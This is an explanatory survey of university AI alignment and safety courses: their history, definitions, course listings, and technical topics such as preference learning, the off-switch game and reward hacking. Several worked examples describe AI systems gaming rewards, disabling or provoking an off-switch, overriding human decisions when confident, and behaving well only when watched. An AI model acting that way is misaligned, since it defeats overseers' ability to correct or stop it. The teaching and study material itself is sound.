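# University courses and syllabi on AI alignment and safety

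## What an alignment course is and where the first ones came from

University courses on AI alignment and safety teach students, for credit towards a degree, why artificial intelligence systems sometimes behave in ways that nobody wanted and what researchers can do about it. A few ran as early as 2018. Most began in late 2023 or later, usually as graduate courses in computer science, and by 2026 mathematicians and philosophers were teaching some as well. Instructors do not agree on what the subject is. Among the courses with "alignment" in their titles, one spends several weeks on the theory of voting and another spends several weeks on how robots learn from demonstrations.

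### What the words mean

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend, but courses differ on whose intentions count. In Stanford University's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, they are those of the system's human operator, while Peter Henderson, in Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), refers to the builder's. In his description of the University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (2023), Daniel Brown writes of AI doing "what we, as humans, actually want", without specifying who "we" are. Scott Niekum's *CS 690S* (2026) at UMass Amherst surveys how researchers have tried to design objectives and control behaviour, "rather than adhering to any particular definition of alignment".

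AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, and misalignment is one source of harm among several. When Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, was planning a safety course, he asked for ideas in an online post, *Call for suggestions*. His list of things that could go wrong included malfunction, misuse, social upheaval, arms races, surveillance, bias, misalignment and loss of control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), covered only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. This excludes misuse, because a person who misuses a system gets the result they intended.

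A credit course counts towards a degree, and the student has to pass it or earn a grade. The work required varies a good deal. Stanford University's *CS 521* (2018), a series of talks by visiting speakers, required students taking it for credit to attend six of the eight talks. Niekum asks for written critiques, programming assignments, quizzes and a project that should come to about half a conference paper. A credit course also appears on the student's transcript, while Stanford University (2024) said that auditing its CS 120, or sitting in without enrolling, would not.

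Many of these courses are graduate seminars, in which master's and doctoral students read research papers and take turns presenting them, with less lecturing than in an ordinary course. Some instructors combine lectures with seminar discussion. Brown, for example, lectures on the foundations, then assigns each student a role in discussing a paper, such as peer reviewer, "archaeologist" or industry practitioner.

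A course's reading list can overstate what its students have read, because instructors expect everyone to do only the required reading. For one session in October 2025, on AI that speeds up its own development, Barak listed thirteen items and marked four of them for reading beforehand. The weekly quizzes in CS 120 don't cover optional readings unless a lecture has covered them. But Niekum's students have to write a critique of each reading, usually two per class, so his list is a fair guide to what they have read.

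A non-credit programme does not count towards a degree. It may be a reading group, an online course or a bootcamp, often run by students or a charity. In *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by MAIA, a student group at MIT, participants meet weekly for eight weeks and do no work between meetings. Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, designed for groups of four to six, has eight weeks of reading and a final project. Student groups often call such a programme an "introductory fellowship", although participants are usually not paid.

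### Four ideas that recur

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's judgements of which answers are better. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly.

Reward hacking is when a system scores well on its stated objective but fails to do what its designers wanted. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no mess could get full reward by covering the camera. Amodei and colleagues class this among the problems that start from a wrong objective, so making the robot more capable would not fix it and may well make it worse. RLHF can have the same problem, because the learned reward only approximates what people want.

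Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, such as writing a program too long for anyone to read. In one proposed method, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The hope is that judging an argument takes less skill than finding the answer.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, then alter those patterns and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

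### From a list of textbooks to a course

*AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) set out how an undergraduate might prepare for the field, but it recommended no alignment course. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, wrote it for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. It consisted almost wholly of ordinary mathematics and computer science: machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning, deep learning and game theory, with complexity theory, formal logic and formal methods as less central subjects. Leike listed specific textbook chapters, such as 1–6 and 8 of Sutton and Barto on reinforcement learning and 1–17 of Russell and Norvig on AI in general. Students could read the books in their free time if their university did not offer a subject. The safety material was mostly in four research papers that he suggested to doctoral students looking for problems, including *Concrete Problems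 in AI Safety*. He advised even these students to build expertise in machine learning first and move to safety later, perhaps in the last year or two of the PhD.

Leike also listed research groups where a student might look for an internship or a doctoral place, including groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Princeton, Stanford and Toronto. All five universities have since taught the subject. In April 2024 the charity added a note saying that the field had progressed substantially and directed readers to the non-credit AI Safety Fundamentals curricula and its own resources. The note named no university courses, though several existed by then.

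At least three courses on AI safety ran in 2018. That spring Chad DeChant taught *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018) at Columbia University. It opened with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI, then covered privacy, liability, unemployment, autonomous weapons and whether AI agents could one day deserve rights. Stanford ran its speaker series, CS 521, the same spring. Its topics included reward hacking, fairness, verification and the car industry. In the autumn Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell taught "Safety and control for artificial general intelligence" at Berkeley, according to *EA syllabi and teaching materials*, a list kept by a volunteer on the effective altruism movement's forum.

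There are fewer records of courses from the next few years. A progress report from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2022) mentioned that Russell had taught a graduate course in spring 2020, with professors of economics and philosophy, on making decisions on behalf of many people. After Ngo's curriculum had reached hundreds of people, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* still claimed that nobody had designed a safety course in the usual university format of lectures, readings and assignments. DeChant's course at Columbia is close to a counterexample, since it assigned books, a mid-term paper and a final project.

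In autumn 2023, Elad Hazan taught an advanced seminar at Princeton, listed on his *Teaching* page as "AI Safety & Alignment", and Brown taught his course at Utah. Roger Grosse followed in winter 2024 with a course on AI alignment at Toronto, which required two written homeworks, a paper presentation and a final project (University of Toronto, 2024). Grosse told his students that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the fifth time anyone had taught the subject as a regular course at a major university, and that all but one of the others had begun in the previous six months.

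Grosse's remark is useful evidence of when the teaching took off, but it is less reliable as an exact count. It allows for only one course from before mid-2023, and 2018 alone had three candidates. Hazan's and Brown's courses fit the six-month window, and Critch and Russell's is the obvious guess for the older one, but Grosse did not name any of the four. He may not have heard of the courses at Columbia and Stanford, or he may have thought that a survey of AI policy and a series of guest talks were not alignment courses. The second view would be reasonable, but a broader definition would give a higher count.

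### The courses by 2026

By 2025 the instructors knew of one another. People in the discussion under *Call for suggestions* named Hazan, Grosse, Henderson and Max Lamparth of Stanford as having taught something similar. Barak's course, Harvard University's *CS 2881R* (2025), ran that autumn, and its head teaching assistant wrote *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* as a guide for people at other universities who wanted to start one. A year later Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at Toronto, pointed his students to lecture notes by Grosse, by Barak and by Lionel Levine of Cornell. His course is also open to people outside Toronto through the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026). Students from the institute's partner universities attend free and others pay 500 Canadian dollars, with a limit of 60 people.

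Courses also came in more formats. Fazl Barez taught Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) over five days. Galen Pogoncheff taught UC Santa Barbara's *AI Alignment* (2026) within the computing major. Aaron Roth taught the University of Pennsylvania's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* as a graduate topics course that opens with how to aggregate conflicting preferences. Stanford has the most entries in the table below, partly because the table includes courses that a stricter list might leave out, such as Udell's *MS&E 318* (2026), on AI under constraints, and *How to make a moral agent* (2026).

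| University | Course | Level or format | Term | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy (COMS W3995) | Needs a prior advanced AI course | Spring 2018 | Chad DeChant |
| Stanford University | Seminar on AI Safety (CS 521) | Speaker seminar | Spring 2018 | Not given |
| UC Berkeley | Safety and control for artificial general intelligence | Not given | Autumn 2018 | Andrew Critch, Stuart Russell |
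| Princeton University | AI Safety & Alignment (COS 597Q) | Advanced seminar | Autumn 2023 | Elad Hazan |
| University of Utah | Human-AI Alignment (CS 6960) | Lectures and paper discussions | Autumn 2023 | Daniel Brown |
| University of Toronto | AI Alignment (csc2547) | Graduate | Winter 2024 | Roger Grosse |
| Stanford University | Introduction to AI Safety (CS 120) | Undergraduate | Autumn 2024 | Max Lamparth |
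| Princeton University | AI Safety & Alignment (COS 598A) | Advanced seminar | Spring 2025 | Peter Henderson |
| Harvard University | AI Safety (CS 2881R) | Graduate | Autumn 2025 | Boaz Barak |
| University of Oxford | AI Safety and Alignment | Five-day intensive | October 2025 | Fazl Barez |
| UC Santa Barbara | AI Alignment (CMPTGCS 130A) | Computing major | Winter 2026 | Galen Pogoncheff |
| Stanford University | Constrained and Safe AI (MS&E 318) | Short lectures and paper discussions | Winter 2026 | Madeleine Udell |
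| Stanford University | How to make a moral agent (CS 186, PHIL 86) | Not given | Spring 2026 | Jared Moore, David Gottlieb |
| UMass Amherst | AI Alignment (CS 690S) | Graduate | Spring and autumn 2026 | Scott Niekum |
| Fields Institute and University of Toronto | Mathematics for AI Safety (MAT1510) | Graduate | Autumn 2026 | Yevgeny Liokumovich |
| University of Pennsylvania | Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment (CIS 7000) | Graduate | August–December, year not given | Aaron Roth |
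| Stanford University | Aligning Superintelligence (MS&E338) | Graduate machine-learning course recommended first | Not given | Not given |

### Why nobody has a firm count

A search of catalogues for the word "alignment" would miss the course on moral agents and Udell's course, which covers alignment strategies for large language models under a title about constraints. More courses are hard to find because they are listed under special-topics numbers, which departments reuse for whatever an instructor wants to teach that year. The University of Toronto's *Past Courses* lists Grosse's alignment course as one instance of "Topics in Machine Learning". Another topics number on the same list, csc2541, was used for a course on models of uncertainty in 2017 and for the training dynamics of neural networks in 2021 and 2022.

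A wide definition includes too many courses. Stanford University's list of courses on safe, robust and trustworthy AI includes advanced feedback control, state estimation and navigation for autonomous systems, as well as the governance of AI. A count based on that list would consist mostly of robotics and control engineering courses, which engineers would have taught whether or not they were labeled AI safety.

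Sources can disagree even about what a single course covers. Niekum's spring 2026 schedule has classes on mechanistic interpretability, red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and scalable oversight. The autumn entry for the same course, in Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026), omits all three and lists demonstrations, preferences, studies of human subjects and self-driving cars. The course may have changed over the summer, but more likely someone wrote the catalogue text years ago and nobody updated it. If so, a researcher who classified courses by their catalogue descriptions would get this one wrong.

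Outsiders cannot read some syllabuses. Stanford keeps the schedule and assignments for its superintelligence course in a document for enrolled students and invited auditors. Brown's public page for the University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* links to the university's teaching platform for the syllabus. A visitor who followed one link on the effective altruism list got the message "You need access". One commenter on Barak's post had taught AI safety in a philosophy department for a couple of years but did not say where. Web pages also disappear. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026), a study of teaching in a neighbouring field, already has a footnote for a course website that is no longer public.

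The closest thing to a published census is in *Beyond Prompting*, where Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) survey what other universities teach before reporting on their own course in Japan. They used public syllabuses and course pages to examine how each course helps students recognise failures, plan and run tests, and argue for remedies. Their table has nine entries, six listed as global and three from Japan, with columns for level, orientation, assessment and the amount of structured technical practice. Two entries, the programmes of the non-profit BlueDot Impact and a set of workshops and seminars at Tokyo and Kyoto, are not degree courses.

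Phan and colleagues call the survey "illustrative rather than exhaustive" and don't explain how they chose the nine courses, so it can't be used to estimate how many courses exist or how fast the number is growing. Its labels also need care. They write that students in Hazan's Princeton seminar replicate or extend safety papers in coding projects, but their table rates the seminar "Limited" for technical practice and mentions only readings and presentations. They also find that Japanese courses lean towards ethics and literacy, with less technical testing than the courses abroad. This is plausible, but it is based on a handful of catalogue descriptions.

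### Five views of the subject

The courses take five different views of what to teach. Niekum and Brown treat alignment as the problem of inferring people's preferences from what they do, say and choose. Stanford's course on superintelligence covers how to keep a future system much smarter than people acting as its operator intends. Roth starts from the fact that people want different things, so someone has to decide how an AI should weigh those wants. Barak and Henderson spend most of their time on current models, how they fail or give way under attack, and whether present safeguards are good enough. CS 120, like DeChant's course before it, covers any AI system whose unreliability or unfairness could do harm, with alignment as one topic among many.

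## Courses that begin with learning human preferences

Programmers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, such as a score to maximise, and assume it is the right one. Stuart Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI and wants researchers to replace it. In *Progress Report*, an account of his Berkeley centre's first four years, Russell (2020) gives the example of social media companies, whose systems choose what people see to maximise "engagement". He blames those systems for pushing people towards extremes. Researchers dispute how large that effect is, but the example doesn't depend on it, because the companies could measure engagement but few users would say it is what they want.

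The case for learning preferences instead is roughly that people care about more things than they can list in advance, and that a system maximising a stated objective will sacrifice any amount of what the objective leaves out for a small gain in what it includes. Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) cite King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he had asked for. A fixed objective also gives a capable system a reason to avoid being stopped, which one slide illustrates with the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

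People reveal a lot about what they want through what they do, choose and correct. Russell therefore proposes that a machine should aim to bring about the future that people prefer, start out uncertain about what that is, and treat their behaviour as evidence. Because the machine is uncertain about what people want, it can benefit from asking them and from letting them stop it.

Scott Niekum's course at UMass Amherst starts from a milder premise than Russell's. According to the Five Colleges catalogue, it is often infeasible to specify objectives accurately, so researchers have to infer them from human data. Someone could accept that without sharing Russell's worries about machines that resist being switched off.

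### Berkeley since 2016

Berkeley was teaching this view before the 2018 courses. In spring 2016, Russell and Anca Dragan, who works on how robots interact with people, taught a graduate course there called *Human-Compatible AI* (CS 294-125).

Russell lists two successors. The first is the 2018 course with Andrew Critch, *Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence* (CS 294-149). The second is *Foundations for Beneficial AI* (CS 294-166), which he taught in spring 2020 with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv.

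His list includes titles and instructors but no topics or readings, so any account of how the emphasis changed between these courses is partly guesswork. The 2018 title suggests a broader subject than one person teaching one robot. Around that time, Critch proved that two AI systems with limited computing power can come to cooperate if each can inspect the other, and the class may have covered some of this work. By 2020 the main subject was how to make decisions on behalf of many people.

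Buchak also studies how people respond to suggestions, which is relevant to a weakness of preference learning. According to Berkeley Science Review's *Provably beneficial artificial intelligence* (2020), a system that tries to learn people's preferences may shift or distort them. A film recommender can raise its score by learning what someone likes or by making their tastes easier to satisfy, and a record of what they watched may not show which happened. Russell's group has since worked on estimating and penalising such shifts.

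Russell's textbook has probably introduced more students to these ideas than his courses have. By his figures, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. The fourth edition, from 2020, covers the risks of fixed objectives and most of the technical material from his centre's papers on the alternative. Instructors who use the book may not teach that material. Daniel Brown's alignment course at Utah assigns the chapter on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical framework for making a sequence of decisions.

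An instructor of a later Berkeley course, *Understanding LLMs: Foundations and Safety*, shared its lecture videos in a short post, *UC Berkeley course on LLMs and ML Safety*. *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) describes five research projects that a student group, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, planned for that term. The group also has a policy fellowship, adapted from a Harvard student group's curriculum, which begins with the difference between AI safety and AI security.

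The teaching has broadened, but this is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) still put learning from human instructions, "especially imperfect human instructions", first among his centre's areas of research.

### From copying people to inferring what they want

Niekum and Brown both start with behaviour cloning, which is simpler than learning preferences. A program learns to copy what a person does in each situation, much as it might learn to label photographs. Brown's readings cover ALVINN, an early neural network that learned to steer a vehicle by copying a human driver.

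Niekum's next class covers what goes wrong. Good drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so a cloned driver that does has few examples of how to recover, and one mistake leads to others. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length.

A method called DAgger, also on Brown's list, reduces the problem. The program drives, a person marks what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains again with those examples added. But even a program that copies the person perfectly repeats their mistakes and contains nothing about what they were trying to do.

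The UMass Amherst schedule for spring 2026 covers reinforcement learning next, then reward hacking. This order is sensible because reinforcement learning requires a designer to state the purpose of the behaviour, which copying leaves out, and reward hacking happens when the designer states it wrongly. Niekum then spends a class on interactive reinforcement learning, where a person gives feedback as the system acts. Brown's examples of this include training a prosthesis controller.

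Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a given behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward.

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. If every situation has a reward of zero, all behaviour is equally good, so a person's behaviour can never rule out that they want nothing. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Methods for inferring rewards therefore need an extra assumption to choose between the candidates, and Niekum devotes a class to each of three approaches.

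Maximum-entropy methods assume that people usually but not always choose well. In the simplest version, the probability that someone takes a particular course of action is proportional to exp(R), where R is its total reward. The program then looks for the rewards that make the observed behaviour most likely. Occupancy matching can train the system without inferring what the person wants, by getting it to reach the same situations and take the same actions in them as often as the person does.

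Bayesian methods assign probabilities to several possible explanations of a person's behavior. Suppose a robot watches a woman cross a park. If she cares only about speed, she will walk round the lawn 10% of the time, and if she also cares about the grass, 80% of the time. If the robot starts from even odds, seeing her walk round the lawn once raises the probability that she cares about the grass to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. Seeing it a second time raises the probability to 98%.

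This assumes the robot has the right explanation on its list. If she goes round because she wrongly thinks there is a fence, every walk makes the robot more confident of something false. Russell accepts that some error of this kind is "somewhat inevitable". His centre's first experiments with real people confirmed that people are more complicated than the simple models allow, though he thinks they also showed that progress is possible.

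### Cooperative learning and the off-switch game

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the person as an expert who performs a task with no interest in what the machine learns. It also doesn't ensure that a machine that learns what someone wants will help them get it. For example, a robot that watched a woman make coffee every morning and adopted her reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself.

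Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) deals with both problems by treating the situation as a two-player game played by a human and a robot. They receive the same reward, which depends on both players' actions and on a quantity, usually written θ, that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates those probabilities as it watches the human act.

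Russell (2017) points out in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* that under the best joint strategy, the robot has an incentive to ask questions first. The human has a reason to teach, perhaps by taking a slower route that shows the robot more. That may be why the University of Utah schedule lists CIRL under "Optimal Teaching". The reading paired with it is about people who choose instructive examples and robots that interpret them accordingly.

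Russell and his colleagues now call such set-ups "assistance games". Their best-known application is to corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Niekum teaches corrigibility and cooperation in a single class. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published a small model of corrigibility called the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide.

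Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +4 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off, and it doesn't need a separate rule requiring it to obey.

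If the human never makes mistakes and asking carries no penalty, deferring is never worse than the other two options, whatever the numbers. Real people do make mistakes, and if the human blocks a good action or allows a bad one at a rate e, deferring is worth 2.4(1 − e) − 2e, or 2.4 − 4.4e. At an error rate of 10%, that is still 1.96. Above about 45%, it is less than the 0.4 the robot gets by acting without asking, so the robot does better not to ask.

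A human who is wrong 45% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, so this looks like a comfortable margin. But it depends heavily on how unsure the robot is. The same payoffs with more confident robots give the following:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
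| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 0.80 | 2.20 | 3.20 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |

A robot that is 99% sure will override anyone it expects to be wrong more than about one time in eighty. This is dangerous unless the robot's confidence is justified. Russell concedes that a system that wrongly believes it already knows people's preferences perfectly can still resist shutdown. He claims only that the paper has "taken a bite out of" the problem.

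Asking a human also causes delay. With the original numbers, asking a perfect human gains 2.0, which justifies a long wait. At 99% confidence it gains 0.05, which almost any delay would outweigh. A related paper from the same group, *Should robots be obedient?*, concluded that the best-performing system is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn. Russell infers that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions. This is in tension with the hope that uncertainty will keep machines deferential, since developers also have strong reasons to make their systems less uncertain.

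### From robots to language models

After CIRL, Niekum moves on to RLHF, which learns from people's comparisons of answers. One class covers "models of human preference", the formulas that connect a person's choices to a reward. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers an answer with reward A to one with reward B is 1 / (1 + exp(B − A)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%.

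This is much the same assumption as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applied to a choice between two answers instead of a whole course of action, so inferring a driver's aims and training a chatbot are related problems. Brown assigns a paper by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Dragan that treats demonstrations, comparisons and other kinds of feedback as choices that all give evidence about the same reward. The methods also share a weakness. If people tend to pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the formula will assign a higher reward to confidence, as if people wanted it.

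Brown's RLHF readings start with early work on comparisons, move on to text summaries, and end with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Students then read *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan from the AI company DeepMind. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, learning from people's evaluations can produce better-than-human performance wherever judging a result is easier than producing it. Where judging is also hard, simpler systems trained in the same way would help the person judge. Scalable oversight, Niekum's last topic before the project presentations, can therefore be seen as preference learning for cases where people can't easily tell which result is better.

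From there the two courses cover different topics. Brown returns to machines that assist people, with two classes on sharing control of a robot between a person and a program and two on interfaces that adapt to their users. One class near the end covers existential risk, and Hadfield-Menell gave a guest lecture the following week. One aim in the University of Utah syllabus is that students should be able to create and evaluate agents that learn from human input. They practise this in homework on behaviour cloning, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF.

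Niekum's spring schedule has 23 classes, not counting the introduction and project presentations. The first 16 are about learning behaviour or objectives, or lay the groundwork for that. The last seven are about the safety of current models and cover mechanistic interpretability, circuit breakers and unlearning (ways to block harmful outputs or remove what a model has learned), AI risks, red teaming, adversarial robustness, deception and scalable oversight.

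Several of those topics don't fit the idea that alignment means learning what people want. Deception is the clearest case, because preference learning relies on people judging what a system does, and people will give high ratings to a system that behaves well only while they are watching. An attacker who talks a model into helping with a crime poses a different problem, since the developer's objective may have been good. Niekum declines to adopt any one definition of alignment, so he can teach all of these topics without treating them as a single problem, but his students have no agreed test of whether a system is aligned.

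Brown's course raises a version of the same difficulty in its class on "Reward Specification Issues". One of the readings, *Inverse Reward Design*, treats the designer's stated reward as evidence of what they meant, reliable mainly in the situations they had in mind. A robot whose designer never thought about ponds should therefore be cautious around them. The other reading covers goal misgeneralisation, where a system trained on a correct reward still learns the wrong goal. For example, if the exit is always on the right during training, a system may learn to go right, and nobody will notice until someone moves the exit. Inferring the designer's intentions more carefully would not prevent this.

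### Does the framework fit language models?

The assistance game describes an agent that holds explicit probabilities about what a person wants and calculates which action is best on average. A language model generates text one token at a time, using patterns learned in training, and nobody can identify a part of it that holds such probabilities. The off-switch result is a theorem about the kind of agent in the assistance game, so it does not guarantee anything about language models.

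RLHF closes less of this gap than it might seem to. Russell defines his proposal by two features: the machine has no fixed, known objective, and it keeps receiving information about preferences while it runs. In basic RLHF, the objective comes from human data, but the model optimises it as though it were correct, which is close to the standard model that Russell wants to replace. A chatbot can ask what a user means and take account of the reply. This is useful and looks like the behaviour an assistance game would call for, but the theory doesn't explain when a chatbot will do it.

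Roger Grosse raised a broader form of the doubt in *About This Course*, the introduction to his 2024 class at Toronto. He defined alignment as whether a system's motivations match human values, and admitted that it was "a little ambiguous" how well this concept suits language models. He answered that future systems may be much more autonomous, and that we should either prepare for them or coordinate to delay them until people are ready. That is a good reason to study agents with goals, but it doesn't show that Russell's account of such agents will describe the ones companies build.

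Russell argues that language models make his project more urgent. He says it isn't enough for a system to seem to work, and that developers should be able to prove it will work in unexpected situations. Nobody designs a language model in the traditional sense, he adds, and it performs its task "according to unknown principles". His main example is a set of Go programs that played better than any human until researchers at his centre beat them with a strategy that no person would fall for.

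The Go result is good evidence that a trained network can be excellent on average and still fail badly, but it does little to show that systems need to learn human preferences. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the programs already had the right objective, and a better understanding of what people wanted would not have prevented the failures.

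## Courses about a future superintelligence

Some alignment instructors teach about a future AI system that would be far more capable than anyone trying to correct it. They worry that this difference in capability would leave people no chance to study its failures at leisure, as researchers could with the weakness they found in Go programs, where losing harms nobody.

Roger Grosse gave a talk at Toronto early in the 2021–22 academic year. In its announcement, Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can deep learning research inform long-term AI safety*, he wrote that once AI systems are far more capable than humans across a broad enough range of skills, people may lose control of any that pursue conflicting objectives. With most new technologies, people deal with problems as they happen, and aircraft designers, for example, have learned a great deal from crashes. That approach fails if the first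 serious accident leaves nobody able to apply the lesson, so at least some of the safety work has to come first.

Superintelligence doesn't exist, so a course can't study it directly. Grosse's 2024 course instead used idealised models, which leave out the practical limits of real machines. Because these models are mathematical, a class can work out exactly what one would do, then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

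Suppose a planner always chooses the plan that scores the most points. It earns one point a minute and has 100 minutes of work ahead, but someone is going to switch it off after ten. It loses two points if it disables the switch. The planner disables the switch, because that scores 98 and leaving it alone scores 10. It would do the same for any penalty below 90 points. If the designer gives it 90 points for being switched off, it leaves the switch alone, because 10 + 90 is more than 98. A student can work out with pencil and paper that this fix creates a new problem. On a day when nobody plans to switch the planner off, it can score almost 190 by working nearly to the end and then provoking someone into pressing the switch.

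### Stanford's course

Stanford University's *Aligning Superintelligence* (MS&E338) is about AI that is much smarter than humans in practically all domains. According to the course page, such AI is plausible within a couple of decades or less. The course defines alignment as acting as the operator intends. Students consider why a superintelligence might not do so, whether that could be catastrophic, and what solutions researchers have proposed. They also discuss the sceptical objection that the operator would just modify the AI or shut it down if it misbehaved.

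The page lists the topics the course leaves out: the alignment of current systems, misuse, conflicting preferences, bias in AI products, misinformation, the moral status of a superintelligence, and how to organise society once one exists. Its reason for excluding misuse is that an ill-intentioned user is a case of misalignment between humans.

Under this definition, a machine that faithfully helped its operator commit a massacre would count as aligned, which sounds perverse. The definition does make the problem small enough to formalise, with one person, one agent and one intention to convey. But an actual operator is likely to be a company whose managers, customers and regulators want different things, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

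The course has five sets of notes:

0. Foundations of reinforcement learning
1. An operator-agent interface
2. Reward hacking
3. Reward uncertainty
4. Reward learning

This course reaches preference learning last, whereas Niekum and Brown teach it from the start. Students first learn how an agent maximises a reward, how an operator might convey one, and what can go wrong if it is inaccurate. They then consider uncertainty and learning as possible remedies. Two of the four listed papers, on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game, come from Russell's group. The others are on reward hacking and debate.

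Besides machine learning, the course page recommends a course that studies agents, such as one in economics or decision analysis. For the project, students can write an opinion piece, a review or a research paper. Allowing opinion pieces makes sense because no superintelligence exists yet to experiment on.

Benjamin Van Roy taught the course in spring 2024, according to his staff profile, Stanford University's *Benjamin Van Roy*. The course page gives neither the instructor nor the year. The course may have run only once, and the department had used the same course number for "Reinforcement Learning: Frontiers" the previous spring. Van Roy has since taught some of the material in a course on Markov decision processes. His December 2025 lecture notes for that course cover reward hacking and reward learning, and Stanford University's *Markov Decision Processes* lists him as teaching it again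 in autumn 2026.

### A definition of reward hacking

The paper on reward hacking that the Stanford course draws on is by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It starts from two reward functions. The true reward measures what people want, and the proxy is what the system actually maximises. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

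J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the robot gets 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two. Under the first policy, the robot cleans the bedroom and kitchen, for a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Under the second, it cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that switches from the first policy to the second raises its proxy reward but leaves the house dirtier.

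Some inaccurate proxies pass the test, as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms:

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic scores above bedroom and kitchen, but is worth less (1 against 2) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom score above kitchen, but are worth less (2.5 against 3) |

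These safe cases disappear if the robot can act at random. In the first row, suppose it always cleans the kitchen, cleans the attic 90% of the time and never cleans the bedroom. Its average proxy reward is 0.9 and its average true reward is 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a system can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two sets of weights rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other, and a system that can randomise can make small changes in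 every direction. Restricting the system to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because there is still room for such changes.

If the set of policies is finite, imperfect but unhackable proxies always exist. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a plainer summary of the work, Skalse doubts that this result is very useful in practice, because the proof essentially makes a tiny change to the true reward.

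This is a problem for preference learning, since no method will recover every detail of what people want. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using learned rewards to train a system under controlled conditions, then checking its behaviour before deployment.

But the definition is very strict, as they admit. It counts every possible pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach. A dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable if some policy solved climate change but left the plates dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to learn such a policy while learning to wash dishes. A proof that hacking is possible doesn't show that it is likely or that it would do much harm.

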